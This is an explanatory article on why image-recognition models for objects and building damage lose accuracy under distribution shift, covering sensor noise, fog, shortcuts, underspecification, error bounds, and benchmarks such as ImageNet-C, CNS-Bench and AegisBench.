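# Image recognition of objects and damage outside the training distribution: how accuracy falls and how it is tested

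## How image recognition finds objects and damage

Image recognition uses computer programs to identify what a photograph, satellite image or video frame shows. Cars use it to find pedestrians, factories use it to find scratched or dented parts, and researchers are building systems that map collapsed buildings after a disaster. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the network on images that people have already labeled with the right answer. The training distribution is the range of scenes, lighting, cameras and labels that these images are drawn from, and how often each occurs.

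An image recognition model can be accurate on images from its training distribution and much less accurate on others. A pedestrian detector trained only on daylight images, for example, may miss people at night. Researchers call this difference between training and later images a distribution shift, and call the later images out-of-distribution (OOD). A model is brittle if its accuracy falls sharply after a change that leaves the object recognisable to a person. A shift can arise at several points between the scene and the model's answer, starting with the camera.

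### From the scene to the image file

A camera lens focuses light onto a sensor. At every pixel, a photodiode converts photons, the particles of light, into electrons, and a converter turns the collected charge into a number. Chugunov (2025), in *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography*, names two main sources of error in that number. The circuitry adds random "read noise". "Shot noise" arises because photons arrive at random moments, so two pixels facing the same grey wall collect slightly different counts. If the average count is N, the typical deviation is √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons is therefore typically off by about 1%, and one that collects 100 by about 10%, which is why dim images look grainy.

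In poor light, a photographer can open the aperture wider, which blurs the background, or lengthen the exposure, which blurs anything that moves. Raising the gain, the factor by which the camera multiplies the sensor's reading, brightens the picture but also amplifies the noise.

Many cameras make some of these adjustments automatically, so dimming the lights in a room does not necessarily test a model on dark images. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes an experiment with a robot arm and two cameras, both with automatic exposure switched on. It reports that cutting the light by a factor of 11.5 left the front camera's images practically unchanged, while images from the camera on the arm's wrist were 19% darker and 8% lower in contrast.

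The sensor's numbers then go through a processing chip. Each pixel has measured only one colour, and the chip fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing). It also corrects the colour balance, suppresses noise and adjusts the tones. The later steps in a conventional chip are sharpening, rounding to 8 bits (256 levels per colour) and lossy compression, usually as JPEG (*FreqAdapt*, 2026). Much of this processing is meant to suit human vision. White balance, for example, imitates how human vision adapts to the colour of the light (*Mobile Computational Photography*, 2021). Two cameras photographing the same cracked wall can therefore produce files that differ in colour, noise and the sharpness of the crack.

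### From pixels to an answer

The network receives the file as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts of objects. The result is a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers, the features. A last layer combines the features into one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

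p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives 88% and 12%. People read these numbers as the model's confidence. Softmax always divides 100% among the model's classes, so a picture of something outside those classes still gets assigned to one of them, sometimes with high confidence.

Four families of model recur in the research:

- **Convolutional networks** slide small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and apply the same weights at every position. They dominated the field for most of the 2010s.
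- **Vision transformers** cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. At each layer they compute how strongly the features of one patch should draw on those of every other patch, which connects distant parts of the image early on.
- **Image-text models** such as OpenAI's CLIP pair an image network with a text network. Training on captioned pictures from the web pushes the features of a picture and its own caption together. To classify an image, a user writes the class names as short phrases, and the program picks the phrase whose features lie closest.
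- **Multimodal chat models** pass image features to a large language model, which answers questions about the picture in words.

CLIP is also a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks. DINOv3 is another, which Meta trained on images without labels.

The last layer's output depends on the task. Classification gives one label for a whole image or crop. Detection draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. Segmentation labels every pixel. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of task matters. A classifier that only decides whether a crop contains a damaged building gives the same answer for an intact house and an empty field. A pixel map merges adjoining houses of the same class into one region, so counting them requires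 further processing. Instance segmentation, which outlines every building separately, avoids both problems but needs more expensive labels.

Change detection compares two images of a place, taken before and after an event, and marks the differences. The earlier image helps to distinguish a ruin from a building site. Cioppa and colleagues point out that recent pre-disaster images often do not exist, and that a house built between the two dates can register as a false change. They would treat the earlier image as optional.

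In video, a typical tracker detects objects in each frame, predicts where each will be in the next, and links the boxes that overlap or look alike. It can therefore keep track of a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one frame. Tracking helps less in lasting conditions such as fog, because the detector can miss the same object in frame after frame.

### Why damage is harder than objects

Unlike a car, damage has no characteristic outline. A crack, a dent, a burn mark and a heap of rubble have little in common except that something has changed. A crack can also look like a cable or a shadow. Satellites photograph buildings from above, so a cracked façade or an internal collapse doesn't show in the image.

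Damage is also rare. In xBD, a widely used collection of satellite images with 850,736 labelled buildings, about three quarters are undamaged, even though every image comes from a disaster. Cioppa and colleagues note that a program that labelled every building undamaged would be 75% accurate. Damage is graded from none through minor and major to destroyed, and the boundaries between grades are vague. Some official maps include the grade "possibly damaged", which reflects the analyst's doubt more than the building's condition.

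*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) tracked 74,128 building labels through two rounds of review. The 187 annotators, most of them high-school students, spent a median of under two seconds on each outlined building or part of a building in satellite images. A committee later changed 36.95% of their labels for satellite images and 25.27% of those for images from crewed aircraft. Even after one reviewer had checked the labels, the committee changed 20.86% of those for satellite images and 6.85% of those for drone images. The drone images were about ten times as sharp, at 3 centimetres per pixel against 30, but the disasters and annotators also differed, so resolution may not explain the whole gap. The committee was also judging from images, so these figures measure how often labels changed in review, not how often they were wrong.

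The damage label a building receives can depend on whether the image came from a drone or a satellite. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from drone and satellite images, using the same damage scale, for 15,814 buildings in the path of three hurricanes. The labels disagreed for 29.02% of the buildings, with the satellite labels showing less damage overall. Without inspections on the ground, nobody can tell which label was right, so a model that matches 80% of such labels is not necessarily right about 80% of the buildings.

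### Training and testing

In each training step, the network computes scores for a batch of images, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Training repeats this step many times. The process favors any cue that predicts the label, including shortcuts, which are cues that occur with the label in the training data but don't define the object or damage.

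A network with enough weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, so developers hold some images back from training. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual division into a training set, which determines the weights, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. They warn that developers who repeatedly reuse the same test set let information about it leak into the model, which makes the test scores too high.

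A held-out score predicts later accuracy only if the later images come from the same distribution as the test images. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats a shared distribution as the default assumption for ordinary training and deployment. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues write in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012) that real applications often violate this assumption. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test images cannot reveal the violation, because both sets then come from the same distribution. The violation may also go unnoticed in the field, because new images arrive without correct answers, and Castro and colleagues observe that accuracy is then difficult or impossible to measure.

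### How researchers score a model

Most scores start from a table of right and wrong answers, the confusion matrix. Suppose a model judges 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are damaged:

| | Model's answer: damaged | Model's answer: undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 60 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false negatives, FN) |
| Undamaged buildings | 30 (false positives, FP) | 870 (true negatives, TN) |

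Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 93%, but answering "undamaged" every time would give 90%. Precision is the share of buildings flagged as damaged that really are damaged, TP/(TP+FP), or 60 of 90 (67%). Recall is the share of damaged buildings that the model finds, TP/(TP+FN), or 60 of 100 (60%).

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN), which is 63% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A model that flagged all 1,000 buildings would have perfect recall but 10% precision, and its F1 would be 18%.

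F1 depends on which class counts as positive. In the same table, F1 for the undamaged class is 96%. Macro-F1, which weights the classes equally, is 80%. Weighting each class by its frequency instead gives an average of 93%, which nearly hides the low F1 for damaged buildings.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region fits the true one. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two equal squares overlap by half of each square's area, their IoU is one third. For segmentation, IoU is calculated from pixel counts as TP/(TP+FP+FN). If the numbers in the table were pixels, the IoU for damage would be 46%, compared with an F1 of 63%. IoU is never higher than F1, but for a single class, ranking models by either measure gives the same order.

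Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Each true box can be matched to only one prediction. For each class, the scoring program sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and computes precision and recall at each point down the list. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for that class, and the mean over classes is mAP. Many researchers also average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which gives tighter boxes a higher score.

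Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that is often wrong can be well calibrated if its confidence is suitably low, and an accurate model can be badly overconfident in the few cases it gets wrong.

Researchers report a loss of accuracy as an absolute drop, in percentage points, or as a relative drop, which is a share of the original score. A fall from 80% to 60% is an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25%. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darkened real photographs by computer, with realistic sensor noise and without raising the gain, and ran a person detector on them. As the simulated light fell from about 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10, mean average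 precision (mAP) fell from 30% to 10% or less. The absolute drop is about 20 points, as in the first example, but the relative drop is at least two thirds.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of image x and label y occurs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify these shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

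In **covariate shift**, the appearance of the images, P(x), changes, but the right label for a given image, P(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. Similarly, a damage model might be trained on clear images of timber houses and then receive hazy images of concrete ones. Here, both what is in front of the camera (the concrete) and how the camera records it (the haze) have changed. Castro and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of change in medical scans, and call a change in how the image is recorded an acquisition shift.

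One standard correction gives more weight to training images that resemble the new ones, but it can't help with night images if the training set contains none.

**Class frequency (prior probability shift, also label or prevalence shift).** The frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but each class looks the same as before. Pedestrians, for example, are common on city streets but rare on motorways, and damage rates vary between disasters. The model from the table has 60% recall and raises a false alarm on one undamaged building in thirty. In a town where 10 buildings in 1,000 are damaged instead of 100, it finds 6 of them and raises 33 false alarms. Precision falls from 67% to 15% while accuracy rises from 93% to 96%, even though the model's error rates within each class are unchanged.

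If the new frequencies are known, developers can correct for them by reweighting the classes.

In **concept shift, or annotation shift**, the meaning of the labels changes, so the same image has a different correct label. One collection of street images may label a pickup "car" and another "truck". In damage mapping, the European Union's Copernicus emergency service marks some buildings as "possibly damaged", whereas the developers of BRIGHT, a large research data set, suggest counting such buildings as intact. A model that follows one convention will make errors when scored under the other. Adjusting the images cannot fix this, and Castro and colleagues see little alternative to relabelling at least part of the data.

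Real shifts often combine these kinds, and it is not possible to tell from a model's answers alone which kind has occurred. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes this point about hospital scans, where a new scanner and a change in how common a disease is can affect a model's outputs in similar ways. Likewise, if the number of buildings a model flags after a storm falls by half, the cause may be milder damage or hazier images.

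## Theory: why accuracy falls when conditions change

A model can lose accuracy in new conditions for two reasons. Either the image no longer contains enough information to recognise the object, or the information is there and the model does not use it correctly. Thick fog that hides a pedestrian is an example of the first problem. The daylight-trained detector that misses people at night is an example of the second, if the people are easy to see in the image. Further training can help with the second problem, but the first usually requires a better camera, more light or another kind of sensor.

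The best possible accuracy on a set of images is the accuracy of a rule that picks the most probable class for each image. Suppose that half the images in a foggy test show clear outlines and half are uniform grey, and that half of each group contain a pedestrian. The best possible accuracy is then 75%, because the rule gets all of the clear images right and, by luck, half of the grey ones. If a model that was perfect in clear weather scores 60% on this test, it has lost 25 points to missing information and 15 to brittleness. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy for real photographs. But if a person or another model scores higher on the same images, the images must contain information that the first model did not use.

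### Information lost in the image

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and daylight that the droplets scatter towards the lens adds a grey veil. For each pixel, the standard equation is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness in clear weather, I is the brightness in fog, and A is the atmospheric light, which is the brightness of the veil. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through. It falls as the distance d or the fog density β increases. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses this equation to add fog to clear photographs, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) still does.

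Fog adds the same amount of light to two surfaces at the same distance, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks by the factor t. Visibility is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the horizon falls to the minimum a person can detect, which the physicist Koschmieder put at 2% in 1924. If visibility is 100 metres, then exp(−100β) = 0.02, so β is about 0.039 per metre. A car 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.96), or about 14%, of its contrast. If the car has a brightness of 50 on a linear scale from 0 to 255, the wall just behind it 150 and the fog 200, then in the foggy image the car is at 179 and the wall at 193, a difference of 14 levels instead of 100.

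These numbers depend on the threshold. *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), uses a threshold of 5%, at which the same car keeps 22% of its contrast. Two experiments "at 100 metres visibility" may therefore have used fog of different densities. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* treats atmospheric light in the equation as constant across the image, which generally holds only by day. WMO also advises more care with visibility figures in rain or snow.

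Software can rearrange the equation to recover J, but it has to divide by t, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies the sensor noise by seven. Fog therefore destroys more information when the image is noisier.

Noise matters most in low light. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 10% darker than the wall behind it. In bright light, the wall might produce 10,000 electrons per pixel and the coat 1,000 fewer, a difference well above the typical shot noise of 100. If the light dims until the wall produces only 100 electrons per pixel, the difference and the noise are both 10. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts the noise tenfold, which is enough to recover a coat but not a crack one pixel wide, so fine damage becomes undetectable before large objects do as light fades.

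Glare can destroy information in an image. A photodiode holds a limited charge, and every pixel that reaches the limit gets the same maximum value. If low sun pushes both a white van and the sky behind it past the limit, the image no longer shows any difference between the two. Neither software nor training can recover that difference, although a model may still infer the van from its wheels and shadow.

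### Shortcuts

Many failures happen on images in which a person can easily see the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many of these failures to shortcuts. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach.

A hypothetical example shows why training produces such rules. Suppose a collection of photographs is half cows and half camels, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of them. A rule that classifies by background is 95% accurate, while one that classifies by the animal's shape is 85% accurate because some animals are small or partly hidden. Training therefore favours the background rule, which also scores higher on held-out photographs from the same collection. In a region where the background matches the animal in only 30% of photographs, the background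 rule's accuracy falls to 30%, while the shape rule's stays at 85%.

Combining the two rules would not help. If each rule is equally accurate for both animals and their errors are independent, the combination that scores best in training follows the background rule whenever the two disagree, so it always gives the same answers as that rule alone.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated shortcut learning with a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the shape. Position and shape had predicted the label equally well in the training images, so nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional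 network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same weights at every position.

A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. A damage model could similarly learn that buildings in a flooded street are usually damaged. One way to test for this is to paste the image of a building into another neighbourhood and see whether its predicted damage changes.

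Collecting more images does not necessarily remove a shortcut, because ten times as many photographs from the same places would still show cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts, and that changing the training images so that a specific shortcut no longer works has been more effective. Their evidence is a collection of examples, so we can't estimate from them what share of the accuracy lost in new conditions is due to shortcuts.

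### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the cow example, the wrong rule scores higher on the ordinary test. If both rules had scored 95%, the network could have learned either one by chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out images but behave differently elsewhere.

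The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection. They then tested all the copies on ordinary images and strongly corrupted ones. The table gives the average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between copies.

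| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on corrupted images, and the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. But the spread of 2.4 points was small compared with the average drop of 56 points. Underspecification explains why near-identical models differ, but most of the drop was common to all 50 copies.

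The table also helps separate the two causes of lost accuracy. BiT scored 55.5% on the same pixelated images, so the images contain enough information for a model to reach at least that accuracy. ResNet-50's score of 19.7% is therefore at least 35.8 points below what was possible.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random seed. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. In a closer comparison of two of the models, calibration was nearly the same for the four familiar camera types but clearly different for the new one.

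### Reweighting the training images

If the new conditions are a different mixture of familiar ones, there is an exact correction. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training image x by

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_train(x)

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training image by how many times as common such an image is in the new conditions as in training. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that the average of these weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the new conditions.

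Suppose 90% of a developer's labelled images are from daytime and 10% from night, and the model is wrong on 5% of the day images and 30% of the night ones. The model's overall error on these images is 7.5%. A customer will use it half by day and half by night. Weighting each day image by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night image by 0.5/0.1, or 5, gives an expected error of 17.5% for that customer.

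The correction relies on two assumptions. The right label for a given image must stay the same (covariate shift), and every kind of image that occurs in the new conditions must also occur in training. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state the second condition formally as a requirement that the support of the new distribution (the set of images that can occur in it) lie within the support of the training distribution. If there were no night images in training, the formula would divide by zero. If there were ten among a thousand, those ten would carry half the total weight, and the estimate would depend heavily on which ten were included.

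The weights are hard to obtain for photographs because no two are exactly alike, so developers have to estimate how common each kind of image is. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much existing work assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit or that its exact value is known. Neither assumption is safe when a model is used in a new city or on a new kind of disaster.

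### A bound on the error in new conditions

A more general result does not require the labels to follow the same rule in both places. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for models that choose between two classes. Leaving out a term for the limited number of images, it is

error in new conditions ≤ error in training conditions + ½ divergence + λ

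The first term on the right is the model's error on images from the training distribution, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The divergence measures how much the two sets of images differ with respect to the family of models in use. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on training images and at some rate on new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of models. Calculating it requires no labels.

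The last term, λ, is the lowest error, summed over both conditions, that any single model in the family could achieve. It is large if the labels in the two conditions conflict. Suppose two agencies photograph the same kinds of building but give opposite labels to 10% of them, because one counts "possibly damaged" as damaged and the other as intact. Any model must be wrong about those buildings for one of the agencies, so λ is at least 10%.

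The proof compares the trained model with the joint best model, which achieves λ. On new images, the trained model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint best model or where the joint best model is wrong. The rate at which the two models disagree is higher on new images than on training images by at most half the divergence. On training images, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

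With a training error of 5%, half the divergence at 20% and λ at 4%, the error in the new conditions is at most 29%. The bound is rarely this informative for a deep network. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, explain that the divergence covers the worst pair of models in the family, although a user cares about only one model. If the family can separate the two sets of images perfectly, as a deep network can probably do with day and night, half the divergence reaches 100% and the bound allows any error. The worst pair is also usually too hard to compute.

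The omitted sampling term is also a problem because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. For a VC dimension of one million and 10,000 images from each condition, the term is about 178, or 17,800%.

Nobody can calculate λ without labels from the new conditions, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that it cannot be left out. In the paper's example, training points sit at odd positions on a line and all have the label 0, while new points sit at the even positions between them and all have the label 1. No point changes its label, and the divergence for simple threshold rules is close to zero. Yet the rule that is perfect on the training points is wrong on nearly all the new ones. This also limits methods that try to make images or features from two places look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation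 theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no single model does well in both places.

### Forecasts from unlabelled images

Researchers have looked for more useful forecasts of accuracy that need only unlabelled images from the new conditions. Garg and colleagues use the model's confidence. If a model is 90% accurate on held-out images, they find the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If 75% of the images from a new city exceed that level, they predict 75% accuracy. In their tests, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Others start from a roughly linear relation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a related pattern that can be used for prediction.

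Such forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Across 11 sets of image data, Rosenfeld and Garg found that the confidence method was off by 6.7 points on average and overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. These figures leave out models trained to make the two sets of images hard to tell apart. Their own method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on training images and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. They assume that the model's error rate rises between the two sets by no more than its rate of disagreement with the critic does. The resulting upper limit on the error held in 98.9% of cases, but it was 15 points away from the true error on average. That imprecision may be acceptable to a user who needs a cautious estimate.

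No method of estimating a model's accuracy under changed conditions is best on every test set. *ALSA* (2025) compares seven methods on four shifted test sets of small photographs, and a different one came closest to the true accuracy on each.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every shift without an assumption about the model or about what stays the same. The damage model from the earlier table shows why. In the town where damage is rarer, 10 of 1,000 buildings are damaged and the model flags 39. It could also flag 39 of 1,000 in a town with about 68 damaged buildings, if flagged and unflagged buildings there are each as likely to be damaged as they were before the shift. The model's output is the same in both cases, but inspecting the 39 flagged buildings would distinguish them, because about 6 would be damaged in the first town and 26 in the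 second.

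## Experiments with digitally altered images

Researchers can directly measure the effect of a distribution shift by digitally changing one thing about a set of labelled images and running the same model on both versions. The object, viewpoint and label stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the alteration. Researchers can also control how severe the alteration is, for example by doubling the noise, which they can't do with real weather. They call an alteration applied at a set severity a corruption.

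Tests with digitally altered images have two weaknesses. Simulated fog or darkness may not resemble real fog or darkness, and developers may have trained their model on the same alterations used in the test.

### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known collection of altered images. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness), and four digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 copies of ResNet-50 on images from this collection.

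Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E(s,c) is the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s,c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions.

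Suppose a model gets 35%, 45%, 55%, 70% and 80% of images wrong at five increasing levels of fog, and AlexNet gets 55%, 65%, 80%, 88% and 92% wrong. The model's error rates add up to 285 and AlexNet's to 380, so the model's corruption error for fog is 285/380, or 75%. This means that it makes three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 75% of the images wrong. ResNet-50's corruption errors range from 57% for changes in brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, and its mean corruption error (mCE) is 76.7%.

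A model can have a low mCE just because it is more accurate on unaltered images, so the relative version of the measure first subtracts each network's error on those images. If the model in the example is wrong on 25% of unaltered images and AlexNet on 44%, fog adds 160 points of error to each sum, and the relative corruption error is 100%. ResNet-50 had a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made far fewer errors than AlexNet on unaltered images (23.9% against 43.5%) but lost slightly more accuracy when the images were corrupted. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, did better, with a relative mCE of 80.1%.

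Both averages weight every corruption equally. For a camera on a car, changes in brightness happen every day and frosted glass is very rare, so the model with the lower mCE is not necessarily the better one.

### Detectors and three-dimensional scenes

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three object detection datasets. Across all corruptions and severities, Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, kept an average of 60% of its score on unaltered images on Pascal VOC and 50% on COCO, two collections of everyday scenes. On COCO, its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 36.3% to 18.2%. It kept only 33% of its score on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects.

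The size of the change in pixel values poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Fog alters nearly every pixel but leaves local edges in place, while impulse noise lowers accuracy far more by replacing a few scattered pixels.

These corruptions don't depend on how far objects are from the camera. The fog in ImageNet-C, for instance, is a random cloud pattern that covers near and distant objects alike. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) computes most of its 20 corruptions from the distance between the camera and what each pixel shows. Its fog follows the standard equation for fog and thickens with distance, camera movement blurs near objects more than far ones, and added lamps cast shadows. If a photograph comes without measured distances, a second network estimates them.

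To check the realism of their images, Kar and colleagues put parts of 200 images out of focus, once with their own method and once with Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. The flat blur from ImageNet-C agreed less well with After Effects. This is evidence that their method gives similar results to After Effects for focus blur, but neither version came from a real lens, and the check did not cover fog.

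### Generated snow and cartoon styles

Snow on the ground, on a roof and in the air is hard to add to an image with a formula. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) instead used a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text by removing noise step by step. They covered 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts: six kinds of weather or bad air, and eight styles such as cartoon, tattoo and pencil sketch. For each class and shift, they trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the generated picture towards that shift. The program multiplies these weights by a number s and adds them to the model's own, so gradually raising s from zero can turn a clear scene into a snowy one. The extra weights stay off for the first quarter of the steps, which keeps the layout roughly the same.

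A strong alteration can destroy the object in an image, and a classifier should not be penalized for failing to recognize it then. Dünkel and colleagues therefore built an automatic filter and tested it on images that people had checked. It removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Because it discarded so many difficult but valid images, the simpler filter made classifiers look more robust than they were.

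The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 images and recorded each classifier's failure points, meaning the lowest s at which it got a given image wrong. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased. With the cartoon style, most failures came abruptly at around s = 1.5, perhaps because the classifiers began to label the images "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Rankings also changed with severity. A standard vision transformer did better than other models on mildly painterly images and worse on strongly painterly ones, so a test at a single severity could have ranked it either above or below them.

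Training made a large difference even when the network stayed the same. On a relative corruption error like the one above, a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet images scored 0.926. Pretraining it on a larger labelled collection lowered the error to 0.722, and pretraining it on ImageNet without labels instead lowered it to 0.636.

Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather with real photographs from the OOD-CV collection. A ResNet-50 trained on that collection stayed at around 95% accuracy on the generated images up to s = 1.5 and then began to decline, but it remained more accurate than on the real photographs of bad weather. The researchers suggest that this is because the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. The generated weather may equally have been too mild, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Generated images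 also isolate a cause less cleanly than images altered by a formula, because the diffusion model learned what "in heavy snow" looks like from captioned pictures. Whatever else tends to appear in snowy pictures can change along with the snow.

### AegisBench: simulated disasters seen from a drone

Rescue teams use drones to look for missing people, often in smoke, floods or darkness, but the usual test images show calm, clear daylight. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) applied nine corruptions at three severities to two collections of such images. HERIDAL has large images of wilderness taken from high altitude, and SARD has smaller images, taken from lower altitude, of actors playing lost or injured people. They trained three different detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) on the unaltered images. They also used unaltered images to fix the confidence threshold once for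 each detector and collection, because a team in the field cannot retune it for weather conditions without labelled images of them.

The table gives recall, the share of people found, at the highest severity. Each range runs from the worst to the best of the three detectors.

| Condition | SARD | HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.9–89.1% | 74.5–79.2% |
| Rain | 77.8–85.5% | 0.3–5.6% |
| Sun glare on water | 62.9–66.6% | 61.4–68.2% |
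| Motion blur | 32.9–47.8% | 0–0.3% |
| Smoke | 30.3–39.1% | 14.8–40.7% |
| Dust | 5.0–16.0% | 7.1–10.4% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

On SARD, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain and all of it in low light. On HERIDAL, they missed nearly everyone at the same rain setting. This is likely because the rain streaks and motion blur are rendered longer in wider images, while most people in both collections are about 32 to 96 pixels across. The strongest motion blur smears a HERIDAL image over 100 pixels, enough to wipe out a person, but a SARD image over only 16. Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn against attributing the difference to altitude, and they have not yet tested a version with the effects scaled to the size of the people.

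Smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in SARD through smoke and 6% through dust. A single physical measurement such as contrast is therefore not enough to predict how far recall, the share of people found, will fall. Glare increased Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655, which recall does not measure.

In the darkest setting, the simulated camera receives 4.5% of the original light, which the researchers compare to dim dusk. No detector found any of the 1,434 people in the two collections. Lowering the confidence threshold would not have helped much, because mAP, which covers all thresholds, was 1% or less. In the mildest setting, with a third of the light, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, while RT-DETR found none. This means that people were still visible in many of those images and that RT-DETR's brittleness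 caused much of its loss.

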